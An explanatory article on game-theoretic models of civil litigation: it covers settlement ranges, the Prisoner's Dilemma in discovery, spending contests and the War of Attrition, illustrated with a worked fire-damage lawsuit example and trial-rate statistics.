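# Game-theoretic models of litigation: Prisoner's Dilemma, War of Attrition, Game of Chicken, coin toss and private information

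## Why a lawsuit that both sides understand should settle

Game-theoretic models of litigation are mathematical accounts of how the two sides of a civil lawsuit decide whether to settle or go to trial, and how much to spend. They belong to law and economics, which uses the methods of economics to study legal rules. Some borrow well-known games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Game of Chicken. Others focus on what each side believes or knows about the case. William Landes and Richard Posner published early work on settlement at the start of the 1970s. Daughety and Reinganum, in their survey *Settlement*, credit a 1983 paper by I.P.L. P'ng as the first in which each side also reasons about what the other will do. All these models are meant to explain why anyone would pay for a trial, or for the long preparation before one, when the two sides could agree on a payment and save the expense.

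### From demand to trial

Suppose a shop owner believes that an electrician's faulty wiring started a fire that did $100,000 of damage. The owner will normally begin by sending a demand letter, which sets out the claim and asks for payment. If they can't agree, the owner files a complaint with a court and pays a fee. This makes the owner the plaintiff, the party who sues, and the electrician the defendant.

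A defendant who ignores the complaint loses by default judgment. One who responds may ask the judge to dismiss the case at once, for instance because the law offers no remedy even if everything in the complaint is true. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, where each side can compel the other to provide documents, written answers and sworn testimony. Discovery can be slow and expensive. Afterwards, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the parties have no real dispute about the important facts. Any remaining claims go to trial before a judge or jury.

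The parties can settle at any point, including during the trial. A settlement is a contract in which the defendant usually pays money and the plaintiff gives up the claim, often by dismissing the suit in a way that bars refiling it.

### How few cases reach trial

According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* (2025), the federal trial courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, of which 1,681, or 0.4%, had reached trial. In 1990 the share was 4.3%. Since then, the number of trials has fallen by more than four-fifths, while closed cases have almost doubled.

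A single class of personal injury suits between citizens of different states lowers the current figure. It accounts for 162,125 of the closed cases but only 115 of the trials in U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken* (2025). Without it, the trial share is about 0.6%. The share also varies by subject, at 1.0% for most employment discrimination suits, 1.6% for ordinary patent suits, and 6.2% for patent suits over generic drugs.

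Trials are just as rare in state courts. *How Low Can They Go?*, by the advocacy group Center for Justice & Democracy, compiles 2024 court statistics from the fifteen states that reported them. Juries resolved no more than 0.28% of civil cases in any of those states. These figures exclude trials before a judge alone. Oregon Courts' *State Trial Courts Cases Tried Analysis* (2025) includes both kinds and lists 365 trials among 64,346 civil cases, or 0.57%. Small claims and landlord-tenant disputes, which Oregon counts separately, reach trial more often, at roughly 4% and 5%.

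Many lawsuits that never reach trial don't settle either. People often say that 95% of lawsuits settle, a number that Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, trace to studies that counted every case without a trial as settled. They used machine-learning models to analyze the docket sheets (the court's running log of a case) of 346,916 federal civil suits from 2016 and 2017. About 57% of the suits contained some resolution by the parties themselves. Even that figure may overstate settlement, because nearly half of those resolutions were bare dismissals by the plaintiff with no sign of a deal on the docket. Counting only explicit signs of agreement lowers the share to 30%, but surely misses some settlements, since parties who have settled sometimes file only a bare dismissal. Many of the remaining cases ended when a judge dismissed them, transferred them to another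 court or granted summary judgment.

### The settlement range

In the fire claim, the running example here, the plaintiff has an even chance of winning $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $15,000. Each side pays its own legal costs whatever the outcome. This is the usual arrangement in the United States and is called the American rule.

If the case goes to trial, the plaintiff wins $100,000 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $50,000, and pays $15,000 in trial costs. Trial is worth $35,000 to the plaintiff. The defendant expects to lose the same $50,000 and also pays $15,000, so trial costs the defendant $65,000 on average. Any payment between $35,000 and $65,000, the settlement range, leaves both better off than a trial would. The width of this range, $30,000, is the settlement surplus, the total trial costs that the two save by settling.

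In symbols, let *p* be the plaintiff's chance of winning, *J* the judgment, and *c*<sub>P</sub> and *c*<sub>D</sub> the two sides' trial costs. Then

- the least the plaintiff will accept is *pJ* − *c*<sub>P</sub>;
- the most the defendant will pay is *pJ* + *c*<sub>D</sub>;
- the surplus is the difference between them, *c*<sub>P</sub> + *c*<sub>D</sub>.

The plaintiff's chance of winning cancels out in the last line. If that chance were 30% instead of 50%, the range would shift down to between $15,000 and $45,000, but it would still be $30,000 wide. As long as both sides agree on the odds, a weak case leaves as much room for a deal as a strong one, though it would settle for less.

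The settlement range shrinks as the parties spend money on the case because, as Daughety and Reinganum point out, only avoidable costs matter to the decision. Once each side has spent $10,000 of its $15,000, the plaintiff will take no less than $45,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $55,000. They can still settle, but two-thirds of what they could have saved has gone to lawyers and experts.

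The arithmetic assumes that both sides care only about the average amount of money they end up with. A party who dislikes risk would give up more to avoid a trial, which would widen the range further.

### Five terms from game theory

The range shows only that both sides would prefer some deal to a trial. Whether two self-interested parties would reach one depends on how they bargain, and game theory is the standard way to analyse bargaining. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan for what a party will do at every point where it has a choice, given what it has seen so far. A payoff is what a party ends up with.

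A *payoff matrix* is a table showing each player's payoff for every combination of choices. Suppose the two lawyers in the fire case plan to meet at the courthouse for settlement talks, but both have lost their note of which day, so each must guess. If they pick the same day, they settle for $50,000 and each side is $15,000 better off than at trial. If they pick different days, the case goes to trial and neither side saves anything. The first number in each cell is the plaintiff's saving and the second is the defendant's.

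| | Defendant's lawyer comes Monday | Defendant's lawyer comes Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| **Plaintiff's lawyer comes Monday** | $15,000, $15,000 | $0, $0 |
| **Plaintiff's lawyer comes Tuesday** | $0, $0 | $15,000, $15,000 |

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both lawyers coming on Monday is an equilibrium, because either one who switched to Tuesday would miss the other. Both coming on Tuesday is also an equilibrium. When a game has more than one equilibrium, the theory alone does not determine which one the players will reach.

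A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best for a party whatever the other party does. Neither day is dominant in the meeting game, since the right day depends on which one the other lawyer chooses. Suppose instead that the plaintiff can add, at no cost, a request for interest that would raise any judgment by $4,000. The request is worth $2,000 on average if the defendant fights the case, and the full $4,000 if the defendant never responds and loses by default. Including it is a dominant strategy because the plaintiff gains in both cases.

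A *mixed strategy* is a choice made at random with chosen probabilities, and it is sometimes the best plan because it is unpredictable. Daughety and Reinganum illustrate it with a soccer goalkeeper who must dive left or right as the kicker shoots. Suppose the goalkeeper stops every shot on the side of the dive and none on the other. If the goalkeeper dives left 70% of the time, the kicker will always shoot right and score 70% of the time. Diving each way half the time holds the kicker to 50%, wherever the shot goes. Similarly, when the plaintiff knows the true damages and the defendant does not, the defendant can do best by randomizing, because never going to court invites inflated demands and always going means paying for many trials.

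*Backward induction* means working out the last decision first and then reasoning back to the start. Suppose the defendant in the fire case makes one final offer just before trial, and the plaintiff then decides whether to accept it. A plaintiff who expects $35,000 from trial will accept at least that much. Knowing this, the defendant offers exactly $35,000 and keeps the whole surplus. If the plaintiff makes the final demand instead, the same reasoning gives $65,000. The case settles either way, but the amount differs by $30,000 depending on who makes the final proposal.

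### The puzzle of trial

Real negotiators rarely have a single final offer. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two parties take turns proposing how to split a surplus, with no limit on the number of offers, and both lose something by waiting. The only outcome consistent with backward reasoning is that they settle immediately and split the surplus about evenly, which in the fire case means a payment of around $50,000.

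If bargaining is free and the parties have complete information, meaning that both know the stakes, the costs and the chance of success and each knows that the other knows them, no case should reach trial. Hubbard (2018), in *Stalling, Conflict, and Settlement*, extends this argument to filing. Most models of this kind begin with a complaint already on file but don't explain why the plaintiff filed it. The parties could have made the same deal earlier and saved the filing costs as well, so the theory implies that they would settle without a lawsuit.

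Trial rates are below 1%, but the theory still doesn't explain why plaintiffs file millions of suits a year, or why those who settle often do so late, after paying much of the cost of litigation. Vasserman and Yildiz (2018), in *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*, cite an older study of Arizona in which 70% of civil cases settled within 30 days of the trial date, and 13% on the date itself. Hidden facts can't easily explain every suit either. Hubbard gives the example of routine debt collection, where often nobody disputes that the debtor owes the money or how much, yet creditors still file thousands of cases in federal court alone. Hubbard's explanation is that without a suit, a defendant can stall even when both sides know everything.

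Scholars of international relations face the same problem. Wars destroy things that both sides could have kept, so two states that understand each other's strength ought to be able to agree on roughly the outcome a war would produce, without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that under very broad conditions there are settlements that rational states would prefer to fighting, and that most of the usual explanations for war don't show what would stop leaders from finding them. Economists face a similar puzzle with strikes.

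Any explanation of trials and late settlements has to drop at least one of the assumptions behind the simple result. Economists have mostly dropped assumptions about what the parties know or believe, but three of the five families of models start with assumptions about how the two sides fight and bargain. The Prisoner's Dilemma drops the assumption that the two sides can bind themselves to keep costs down, so each spends heavily for fear that the other will. The War of Attrition drops the assumption that bargaining is free, since the dispute ends only when one side quits and both pay for as long as they wait. The Game of Chicken drops the assumption that a party can always soften its position in time. Each side holds out to make the other yield, at the risk of a trial that hurts them both. The coin-toss model drops the assumption that the two sides share an estimate of the odds, because in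 a close case each may honestly rate its own chances higher than the other side does. Models of private information drop the assumption that both sides know the same facts, so a defendant who receives a high demand cannot tell whether the plaintiff has a strong case or is bluffing.

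## The Prisoner's Dilemma: each side spends because the other might

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, devised it in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker named it and added the story. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects separately and can prove only a minor offence. In the version in *Beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma* (McAdams, 2008), each suspect gets one year in prison if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets five years. If both confess, both get three. Whatever the other does, a suspect serves less time by confessing, so both confess and serve three years instead of one.

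### A game of hiding evidence

*Disputing Through Agents* (Gilson and Mnookin, 1994) models discovery as a similar game. Two parties, Able and Baker, dispute how to divide $100. Each holds favorable and unfavorable evidence that the other has not seen, and neither has a lawyer. The parties simultaneously give the judge and each other sealed envelopes. Each party can disclose all its relevant evidence, at no cost to the other side, or hide what is unfavorable. If it hides evidence, the other side must spend $15 to force out some of what is missing, and never gets all of it. The judge then divides the $100 based on the evidence available.

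If both disclose, each gets $50. If both hide, the judge still divides the money evenly, but each has spent $15 and keeps $35. If only one hides, the judge sees all of the discloser's weak points but only some of the hider's, and awards the hider $70. The discloser gets $30 but has spent $15 forcing out evidence, and so keeps $15. The first number in each cell is Able's.

| | Baker discloses | Baker hides |
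|---|---|---|
| **Able discloses** | $50, $50 | $15, $70 |
| **Able hides** | $70, $15 | $35, $35 |

If Baker discloses, Able gets $70 by hiding and $50 by disclosing. If Baker hides, Able gets $35 by hiding and $15 by disclosing. Hiding is better by $20 in both cases, so it is Able's dominant strategy. The same is true for Baker, so the only equilibrium is for both to hide. Hiding gains a party $20 but costs the other party $35, the $20 plus $15 in costs. When both hide, the $20 gains and losses cancel out, and each party ends up $15 worse off than if both had disclosed.

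The bottom right cell, multiplied by a thousand, gives the payoffs from trial in the fire case. The plaintiff expects $35,000. The defendant expects to pay $65,000, and so keeps $35,000 of the $100,000 at stake. If both sides disclosed everything, the plaintiff would expect $50,000 and neither side would spend anything.

### Which lawsuits fit the game

A dispute is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if each party does best by hiding information while the other discloses, does worst by disclosing while the other hides, and prefers mutual disclosure to mutual hiding. Gilson and Mnookin think this is plausible for many lawsuits. Cooperation lowers the parties' combined legal costs, and parties who talk openly may find a deal that no judge could order, such as the transfer of a property that the plaintiff values more than the defendant does. But a party that discloses alone often gives its opponent an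 advantage.

In some other disputes, a party does best when both cooperate, and would hide evidence only if it expected the other to do so. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A believable promise is enough to solve it, since neither side gains by breaking its word. In still other disputes, the defendant profits from delay. A defendant who expects to pay $50,000 and can earn 8% a year on the money makes $16,000 by putting off payment for four years, unless the court adds interest to the judgment. That is more than the $15,000 cost of the trial, so this defendant would prefer a long fight to a quick exchange of evidence.

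Legal writers don't always check whether a problem has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. McAdams found the game in more than 3,000 law review publications and argues that scholars often apply it to problems it doesn't fit. Part of its appeal is that it has a single equilibrium and that a legal penalty can make everyone better off.

Grimm and Williams (2013), in *The [Judicial] Beatings Will Continue until Morale Improves*, argue that discovery is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but one of their illustrations, about the cost of searching electronic files, is a Game of Chicken. If both sides cooperate, each pays $3,000. If only one does, it pays $5,000 and the other pays $1,000. If neither does, each pays $7,000. A side that expects the other to refuse saves $2,000 by cooperating, so refusing is not dominant. Their other tables, which use points instead of dollars, do describe a Prisoner's Dilemma.

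### Why the parties can't just promise to disclose

Unlike the suspects in the original story, litigants can sign contracts that a court will enforce. If Able and Baker could bind themselves to disclose everything, the dilemma would disappear.

Gilson and Mnookin reply that such a contract is hard to write and harder to enforce. The parties can easily agree on a schedule or a maximum number of depositions, which are sessions of sworn questioning before trial. A promise to disclose all material information is much vaguer. One side may know that the other has broken it and still be unable to prove this to a judge.

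A judge who tries to enforce a general duty to cooperate has the same difficulty. The side answering a request has a reason to exaggerate the burden, while the requesting side has a reason to understate it. The judge could settle the question by seeing all the documents, but by then the answering side would already have paid for the search.

A penalty deters hiding only if it is large enough to offset the chance of escaping it. In the fire case, hiding is worth $20,000. If judges caught one hider in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000, twice the claim.

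Grimm and Williams are more optimistic about what courts can do. Grimm was a federal judge when the article appeared. They want judges to take charge of discovery from the start, with orders that limit its scope and make cooperation relevant to later rulings. Courts can also respond afterward. In a South Carolina trade secrets case they describe, the court cut the winning side's request for legal fees by 60%, partly because of the time that side had spent on discovery. Much of the electronic evidence had made no material difference to the case. Gilson and Mnookin's solution relies more on lawyers with reputations for cooperating than on judges.

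### Requests that cost more to answer than to send

A party can also run up its opponent's costs by requesting too much in discovery. John Setear, then a defense analyst at RAND, compared discovery with nuclear deterrence in *The Barrister and the Bomb* (1989). Elliott's *How We Got Here* (2018) describes Setear's main contribution as separating two benefits of a discovery request: the "informational" benefit of what the requesting side learns, and the "impositional" benefit of the expense forced on the other side. In American courts, the side that answers a request normally pays the cost of answering, a presumption that Elliott traces to a 1978 Supreme Court decision.

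Suppose the plaintiff in the fire case spends $500 on a request that would cost the defendant $10,000 to answer. A settlement would now save the defendant that $10,000 too, so the most the defendant will pay rises from $65,000 to $75,000. If the two sides split the surplus evenly, the settlement rises from $50,000 to $55,000. The defendant can send back an equally burdensome request, which lowers the plaintiff's minimum to $25,000 and returns the settlement to $50,000. Each side gains $4,500 by sending a request, whatever the other does. When both send one, each wastes $500, and each loses another $10,000 if they don't settle before the answers are due.

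Judges disagree about how common such tactics are. *The Shock of Discovery* (Peyre and Olson 1988) reports on a conference where Setear presented an early version of the argument. In a poll commissioned for the conference, 73% of federal judges and 64% of state judges said that the use of discovery to intimidate opponents or raise the stakes was a major cause of excessive costs. But Judge Jack Weinstein said there that, in his experience, lawyers did not greatly abuse discovery.

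Both views could be right, because most cases involve little discovery. *Opting Out of Discovery* (2018) cites a sample in which 38% of cases had none. Elliott notes that two decades of research had found extensive discovery only in a subset of cases, typically those with high stakes and a lot of conflict. The dilemma therefore describes a costly minority of lawsuits better than it describes ordinary ones.

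### Whether repeated moves encourage restraint

With sealed envelopes, each side moves only once, but a real lawsuit involves many requests, depositions and motions, so each side can see what the other did last time and respond.

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose Able and Baker play the $100 game repeatedly, and each plans to disclose until the other hides, then to hide in every later round. A party that hides gains $20 at once but loses $15 in each later round, because it gets $35 instead of $50. Each party does at least as well by disclosing if the chance of another round is always at least four in seven, or about 57%. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held a computer tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The winner was a simple strategy called tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move.

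Gilson and Mnookin doubt that this helps within a single lawsuit. Their first reason is that the parties can usually foresee the end. In the last round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both hide. Nothing done earlier can change that, so by backward induction both hide from the start. In some later theory, cooperation can survive a known end if there are enough rounds and each player thinks that some opponents always cooperate. Gilson and Mnookin accept this result but consider its conditions too demanding for most suits.

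Their other reason is that moves in litigation are ambiguous. An incomplete answer to a request may be a trick, an honest mistake or a reasonable objection. Two parties who both follow tit for tat can end up taking turns retaliating after one misunderstanding.

Setear argued for reforms that would break discovery into smaller requests, so that the two sides could develop habits of restraint and reciprocity. Suppose Able and Baker divided their exchange into ten equal steps. A party that disclosed first and found the other hiding would lose $2 instead of $20, and could stop there. Smaller steps should also be easier to interpret. But there would still be a last step, and two parties who reasoned backward from it would hide from the start. The proposal therefore works only if litigants don't reason that far ahead, or believe that some opponents are reliably cooperative. Setear did not expect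 restraint to emerge under the existing rules, and Peyre and Olson report the paper's conclusion that it would tend to break down given the actual structure of litigation.

Grimm and Williams recommend an approach similar to taking smaller steps, in which a judge divides discovery into two phases. The parties first exchange the most essential facts, and can get more only by showing good cause. Judges who have tried this say the parties rarely come back for the second phase. This may be a sign of growing cooperation, but the side requesting the second phase may have to pay for it, which is enough reason not to ask.

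Maura Grossman, whose objections Grimm and Williams discuss, questions whether electronic discovery is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the sides do not make a single, irrevocable choice without knowing what the other has chosen. Grossman also warns that the label may become self-fulfilling, since lawyers who believe in the dilemma will think it rational to behave badly.

### A race to spend

Real litigants choose how much to spend, not just whether to cooperate. Economists often model this choice as a contest, in which spending more raises a player's chance of winning. In the best-known version, by Gordon Tullock, a player's chance equals its share of total spending. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024), an experimental study, gave participants the example of three players who spend 20, 30 and 50 points. The player who spends 20 has a 20% chance of winning the prize. All three lose what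 they spent, whoever wins.

Let *x* be the plaintiff's spending, *y* the defendant's, and *J* the judgment. The evidence favors neither side, so only spending matters.

- The plaintiff expects to end up with *Jx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.
- The defendant expects to lose *Jx*/(*x* + *y*) + *y*.

One more dollar from the plaintiff raises the expected judgment by *Jy*/(*x* + *y*)². The plaintiff should keep spending until this gain falls to one dollar. The defendant should likewise spend until *Jx*/(*x* + *y*)² equals one. Both conditions can hold only if *x* and *y* are equal, and substituting *x* for *y* gives *x* = *J*/4.

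Each side therefore spends a quarter of the stakes. In the fire case, each spends $25,000 instead of the usual $15,000, so together they spend half of the disputed amount on litigation. The plaintiff still wins half the time, as if both had spent $1,000.

The two sides can't easily hold their spending at a lower level. If each spent $4,000, the plaintiff would expect to keep $46,000. By raising its spending to $16,000, the plaintiff would win 80% of the time and expect to keep $64,000. The defendant's best reply would be to spend $24,000, and the plaintiff's best reply to that would be to spend close to $25,000.

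This is a costly race, but it is not strictly a Prisoner's Dilemma, because no level of spending is best against everything the other side might do.

| If the other side spends | A party does best to spend |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $9,000 |
| $4,000 | $16,000 |
| $9,000 | $21,000 |
| $25,000 | $25,000 |
| $49,000 | $21,000 |
| $81,000 | $9,000 |

It never pays to spend more than $25,000, because a modest budget wins most of the time against an opponent who spends little, and matching an opponent who spends a great deal costs more than it is worth.

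The contest does become a Prisoner's Dilemma if the parties can choose only between spending $15,000 and spending $25,000. If both spend $15,000, each expects to keep $35,000 of the $100,000. If only one spends $25,000, that side expects to keep $37,500 and the other $22,500. If both spend $25,000, each expects to keep $25,000. Spending $25,000 is now the dominant strategy for each side, although both would be better off if they each spent $15,000.

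Chen and Rodrigues-Neto (2017) report in *Emotions in Civil Litigation* that people in laboratory contests usually spend even more than the theory predicts. They suggest that people enjoy winning for its own sake and may also want to hurt their opponents. If winning were worth an extra $20,000 to each side in the fire case, each would spend $30,000. Chen and Rodrigues-Neto knew of no study that measured such emotions in real lawsuits, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

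### When the merits also count

In the basic contest, a plaintiff with a hopeless claim can win half the time by matching the defendant's spending. Courts also respond to evidence and law, and later models try to account for these as well as spending. *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* (Katz 1988) leaves out settlement to focus on how the parties behave at trial. In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne 2001), success depends on the defendant's true degree of fault and each side's effort.

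To include the merits, let *m* be the plaintiff's chance of winning when both sides spend the same amount. The plaintiff's chance is then *mx*/(*mx* + (1 − *m*)*y*), and in equilibrium each side spends *m*(1 − *m*)*J*. That is still $25,000 in an even case, but it falls to $16,000 when *m* is 80% and $9,000 when *m* is 90%. Each side spends less in a lopsided case because an extra dollar changes the plaintiff's chance of winning by less.

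Hirshleifer and Osborne judge a legal system by how closely the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault and by how much the two sides spend in total. They find that both measures depend on how decisive effort is relative to true fault. The formula can represent decisiveness by raising each side's spending to a power *r* between 0 and 1. Each side then spends *r* times the earlier amount. If *r* is 0.6, each side in an even case spends $15,000, the trial cost in the running example.

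In this simple version, the two sides spend the same amount, so the plaintiff still wins with probability *m* and the money is wasted. Spending does change the odds when one side has more to lose. Suppose the case is even and *r* is 1, but the defendant has $200,000 at stake because other customers are waiting to bring similar claims. The defendant would spend about $44,000 and the plaintiff about $22,000, and the plaintiff's chance of winning would fall from a half to a third.

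### Why an expensive trial should encourage settlement

These models explain high spending better than they explain the failure to settle. In Gilson and Mnookin's game, the judge decides the dispute whatever the parties choose, and they have no chance to settle first. If they did, both could foresee that playing the game would leave them with $35 each and would prefer to split the $100 evenly.

The contest leads to the same conclusion. When each side expects to spend $25,000, the plaintiff will accept as little as $25,000 and the defendant will pay as much as $75,000. The settlement surplus grows from $30,000 to $50,000 because the more both sides expect to spend on the fight, the more they can save by settling.

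A settlement also avoids the enforcement problem that makes cooperation in discovery difficult. A court may be unable to tell whether a party has disclosed everything, but it can easily tell whether the defendant has paid an agreed $50,000. The parties can therefore make a binding agreement to settle even when they cannot make one to limit their spending on litigation.

The bargaining itself may be a Prisoner's Dilemma, as the legal scholar Wayne Eastman argued in a 1996 article that McAdams cites. Suppose each side in the fire case can bargain hard or soft. Two soft bargainers settle at once for $50,000, while a hard bargainer gets $10,000 more out of a soft one. If two hard bargainers also settle for $50,000 but waste $5,000 each first, bargaining hard is dominant, and the result is a late and expensive settlement. If two hard bargainers instead end up at trial, each keeps only $35,000,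 which is less than the $40,000 a soft bargainer keeps against a hard one, so bargaining hard is no longer dominant. The dilemma therefore explains money wasted before a settlement more easily than it explains a trial.

Even full cooperation in discovery might not prevent trials. *An Economic Model of Legal Discovery* (Cooter and Rubinfeld, 1994) models a case as going to trial when the two sides' optimism about the result outweighs what they would save by settling. A party has good reason to volunteer facts that would correct an overconfident opponent, and to keep quiet about facts that would encourage a pessimistic one. Forcing a party to disclose the encouraging facts can turn a likely settlement into a trial. But sharing information also tends to bring the two sides' estimates closer together, which makes settlement more likely. Mutual disclosure would save Able and Baker $15 each, but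 in a real lawsuit its effect on the chance of trial depends on what the disclosed facts show.

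## The War of Attrition: each side pays to wait for the other to give up

In the War of Attrition, two parties compete for a prize that only one can have. Both pay for as long as they stay in the contest, and the first to quit loses. Each party chooses only when to stop, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the parties choose how to fight.

The game comes from biology. Maynard Smith (1974) developed it in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* to explain how animals settle disputes without injuring each other. Some use what he called a display, a contest without physical contact won by whichever animal continues longer. A long display wastes time and energy, and the winner loses as much of both as the loser. Economists later applied the game to price wars, strikes and other standoffs. In a lawsuit, the costs are mostly legal bills, and a side quits by dropping the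 claim or paying it in full.

### How long each side waits

Suppose the fire claim has no trial date and each side pays its lawyer $5,000 a month. The plaintiff can give up and get nothing, or the defendant can give up and pay the full $100,000. Each side is therefore $100,000 better off if the other gives up first.

If both sides follow the same plan, it has to be a mixed strategy, in which each side quits at an unpredictable time. A fixed date wouldn't work. If both planned to quit after six months, either could win by staying a day longer. If both planned to quit after two years, each would spend $120,000 for an even chance of $100,000, and would do better to quit at once.

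A side randomizes between quitting and staying only if the two are equally good for it. Let *V* be the prize, *c* the monthly cost of staying, and *h* the chance that the other side quits in a given month.

- Staying one more month costs *c*.
- Staying wins *V* with probability *h*, so it gains *hV* on average.

The cost and the gain are equal when *h* = *c*/*V*, which is $5,000 divided by $100,000, or 5% a month. Each side must quit at this rate to keep the other indifferent. (The formula treats time as continuous. For sides that decide once per period, Morgan (2005), in *Supplemental Notes on Wars of Attrition*, derives a chance of 1/(1 + *v*), where *v* is the prize divided by the cost per period. With monthly decisions, that is 1/21, or 4.8%.)

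The contest ends when either side quits, which happens at a rate of 10% a month, so it lasts ten months on average. The two sides together spend $10,000 a month, so their expected spending is $100,000, the full value of the prize. Each side wins half the time and spends $50,000 on average, so neither expects to end up better off than if it had quit on the first day.

About 37% of these contests last more than ten months, and about 14% last more than twenty, by which time each side has spent more than the prize is worth.

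Higher monthly legal bills shorten the contest but don't change its expected total cost. If each side paid $10,000 a month, each would quit at a rate of 10% a month and the average contest would last five months, again costing the two sides $100,000 in total. Since only avoidable costs matter, the chance that the contest ends next month is the same after two years as after two weeks. Morgan says that Nathan Myhrvold and colleagues found that the chance of a settlement in technology patent suits did not depend on how long the case had lasted. The finding fits the game, but a steady stream of rulings or new offers could produce the same pattern.

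It also doesn't help a side to say how long it will wait. Maynard Smith points out that if such announcements could settle a contest, everyone would announce that they would go on forever. In a study he cites of Siamese fighting fish, contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end.

### When one side quits at once

The game has other equilibria in which neither side spends anything on waiting. If the plaintiff plans never to quit, the defendant can only lose money by waiting and so pays at once. The plaintiff's plan then costs nothing, because the plaintiff never has to carry it out. In another equilibrium, the defendant plans never to quit and the plaintiff drops the claim at once.

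There are also many equilibria in between. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, show that one side can quit at the start with some probability. If it doesn't, both sides continue as before, each quitting at a rate of 5% a month in the fire case. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022) lists the large number of equilibria as the first difficulty in applying the game.

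In the mixed equilibrium, the side with higher costs is more likely to win. Suppose the defendant's lawyer charges $10,000 a month, while the plaintiff's still charges $5,000. To keep the defendant indifferent between continuing and quitting, the plaintiff must have a 10% chance of quitting each month, while the defendant's chance is only 5%. The plaintiff therefore loses two-thirds of the time, despite having lower costs. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls this equilibrium "quirky", and Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, considers it implausible.

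Even a difference that has nothing to do with strength can determine who quits. Maynard Smith describes an experiment in which the researcher Kummer left a male baboon with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. The second male then avoided a fight with the first. When Kummer reversed the males' roles with another female, the male who had been with her first again kept her. Such a convention lets both sides avoid a fight, and neither gains by breaking the convention alone. In litigation, if everyone expected a particular insurer never to give in, claimants would drop their claims at once, and the insurer would never pay for a long lawsuit.

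### How private values and deep pockets select the loser

A side may care about winning for reasons its opponent can't see. A defendant may fear for its reputation, for example, or a plaintiff may badly want an apology. Suppose each side privately values winning at somewhere between zero and $200,000, with every amount equally likely, and each still pays $5,000 a month. In the symmetric equilibrium, a side that values winning at *v* dollars stays until it has spent 200,000 × ln(200,000/(200,000 − *v*)) − *v* dollars.

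| Private value of winning | Time before quitting |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1.5 months |
| $100,000 | 7.7 months |
| $150,000 | 25 months |

In this version, the side that values winning less quits first, and the contest lasts as long as that side is willing to stay. Neither side needs to randomize. The delay is costly, but it reveals which side values winning more.

Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found that the game still has a continuum of asymmetric equilibria even when values are private. In these, the two sides can behave very differently because of a visible but irrelevant difference between them.

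Later theorists reduced the number of possible equilibria by making small changes to the game. In *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson allow for irrational behavior by each player. Depending on the type of irrationality, the only remaining equilibrium can be one in which the weaker side, such as the more impatient one, concedes at once.

Myatt considers three alternative changes to a War of Attrition with private values. One is a small chance that a side is unable to quit, another is a distant time limit after which chance decides the winner, and the third makes the winner's costs depend partly on how long it had planned to stay. Under each change, the side that others expect to value the prize less almost always quits immediately, even if it values the prize more. Litigants would therefore have good reason to look determined, however much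 they valued winning. Myatt concludes that the War of Attrition can't by itself explain delay. But a real fight is possible when the two sides look nearly equal or the changes to the game are more than tiny.

A difference in money can determine who gives up in much the same way. Suppose both sides know that the plaintiff can afford six months and the defendant seven. In the sixth month the defendant will certainly stay, because one more month costs $5,000 and wins $100,000. The plaintiff gains nothing by paying for the sixth month, and so quits before it. The same reasoning applies to the fifth month and each earlier one, so the plaintiff gives up on the first day because the defendant can afford one more month.

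If both sides know who has more money, the poorer one should surrender quickly. A long fight that drains the poorer side makes sense only if the two can't see each other's budgets or misjudge them. Some evidence from patent suits is consistent with this. *Enforcement of Patent Rights in the United States* examines recorded American suits from 1978 to 1999 and finds that the observed characteristics of patents and their owners affected who sued, but had almost no effect on whether a suit settled or who won at trial. It concludes that advantages in resolving disputes matter before anyone files. Advantages that the data don't capture could still matter later.

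Litigation does sometimes exhaust a party, though. Lin, Liu and Whalley's *How Do Firms Resolve Patent Disputes?* mentions Akimbo Systems, a video-on-demand startup that shut down partly because of the cost of defending a patent suit by a competitor, ReplayTV.

A poorer plaintiff can sometimes find an investor to pay the legal bills in return for a share of any recovery. In the model of *Financing the litigation arms race* (Antill and Grenadier, 2023), this funding strengthens the plaintiff and can deter the defendant from costly maneuvers. It can also lead to larger transfers that are wasteful, so the two sides together may end up better or worse off.

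### Why a trial date changes the game

*The Poker-Litigation Game* (2015) notes that scholars have modeled litigation as a War of Attrition. But a lawsuit can end even if neither side gives up, because a court eventually decides it.

In the running example, the plaintiff expects $35,000 from a trial and gets nothing by giving up, while the defendant expects to pay $65,000 at trial and pays $100,000 by giving up. Each side is therefore $35,000 better off going to trial than conceding in full, whatever it expects the other to do. Neither will concede, so if full concession is the only alternative to trial, the case will be tried. This matches a general result in Hendricks and colleagues that it is an equilibrium for both players to wait until the end whenever each prefers the final outcome to quitting at the start.

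Attrition becomes possible if the trial is far enough away. An even chance of $100,000 is worth $50,000, or ten months of legal bills at $5,000 a month. If the trial is sixteen months away, reaching it costs each side $80,000 instead of $15,000. If both sides wait for it, each ends up $30,000 worse off on average than if it had conceded on the first day.

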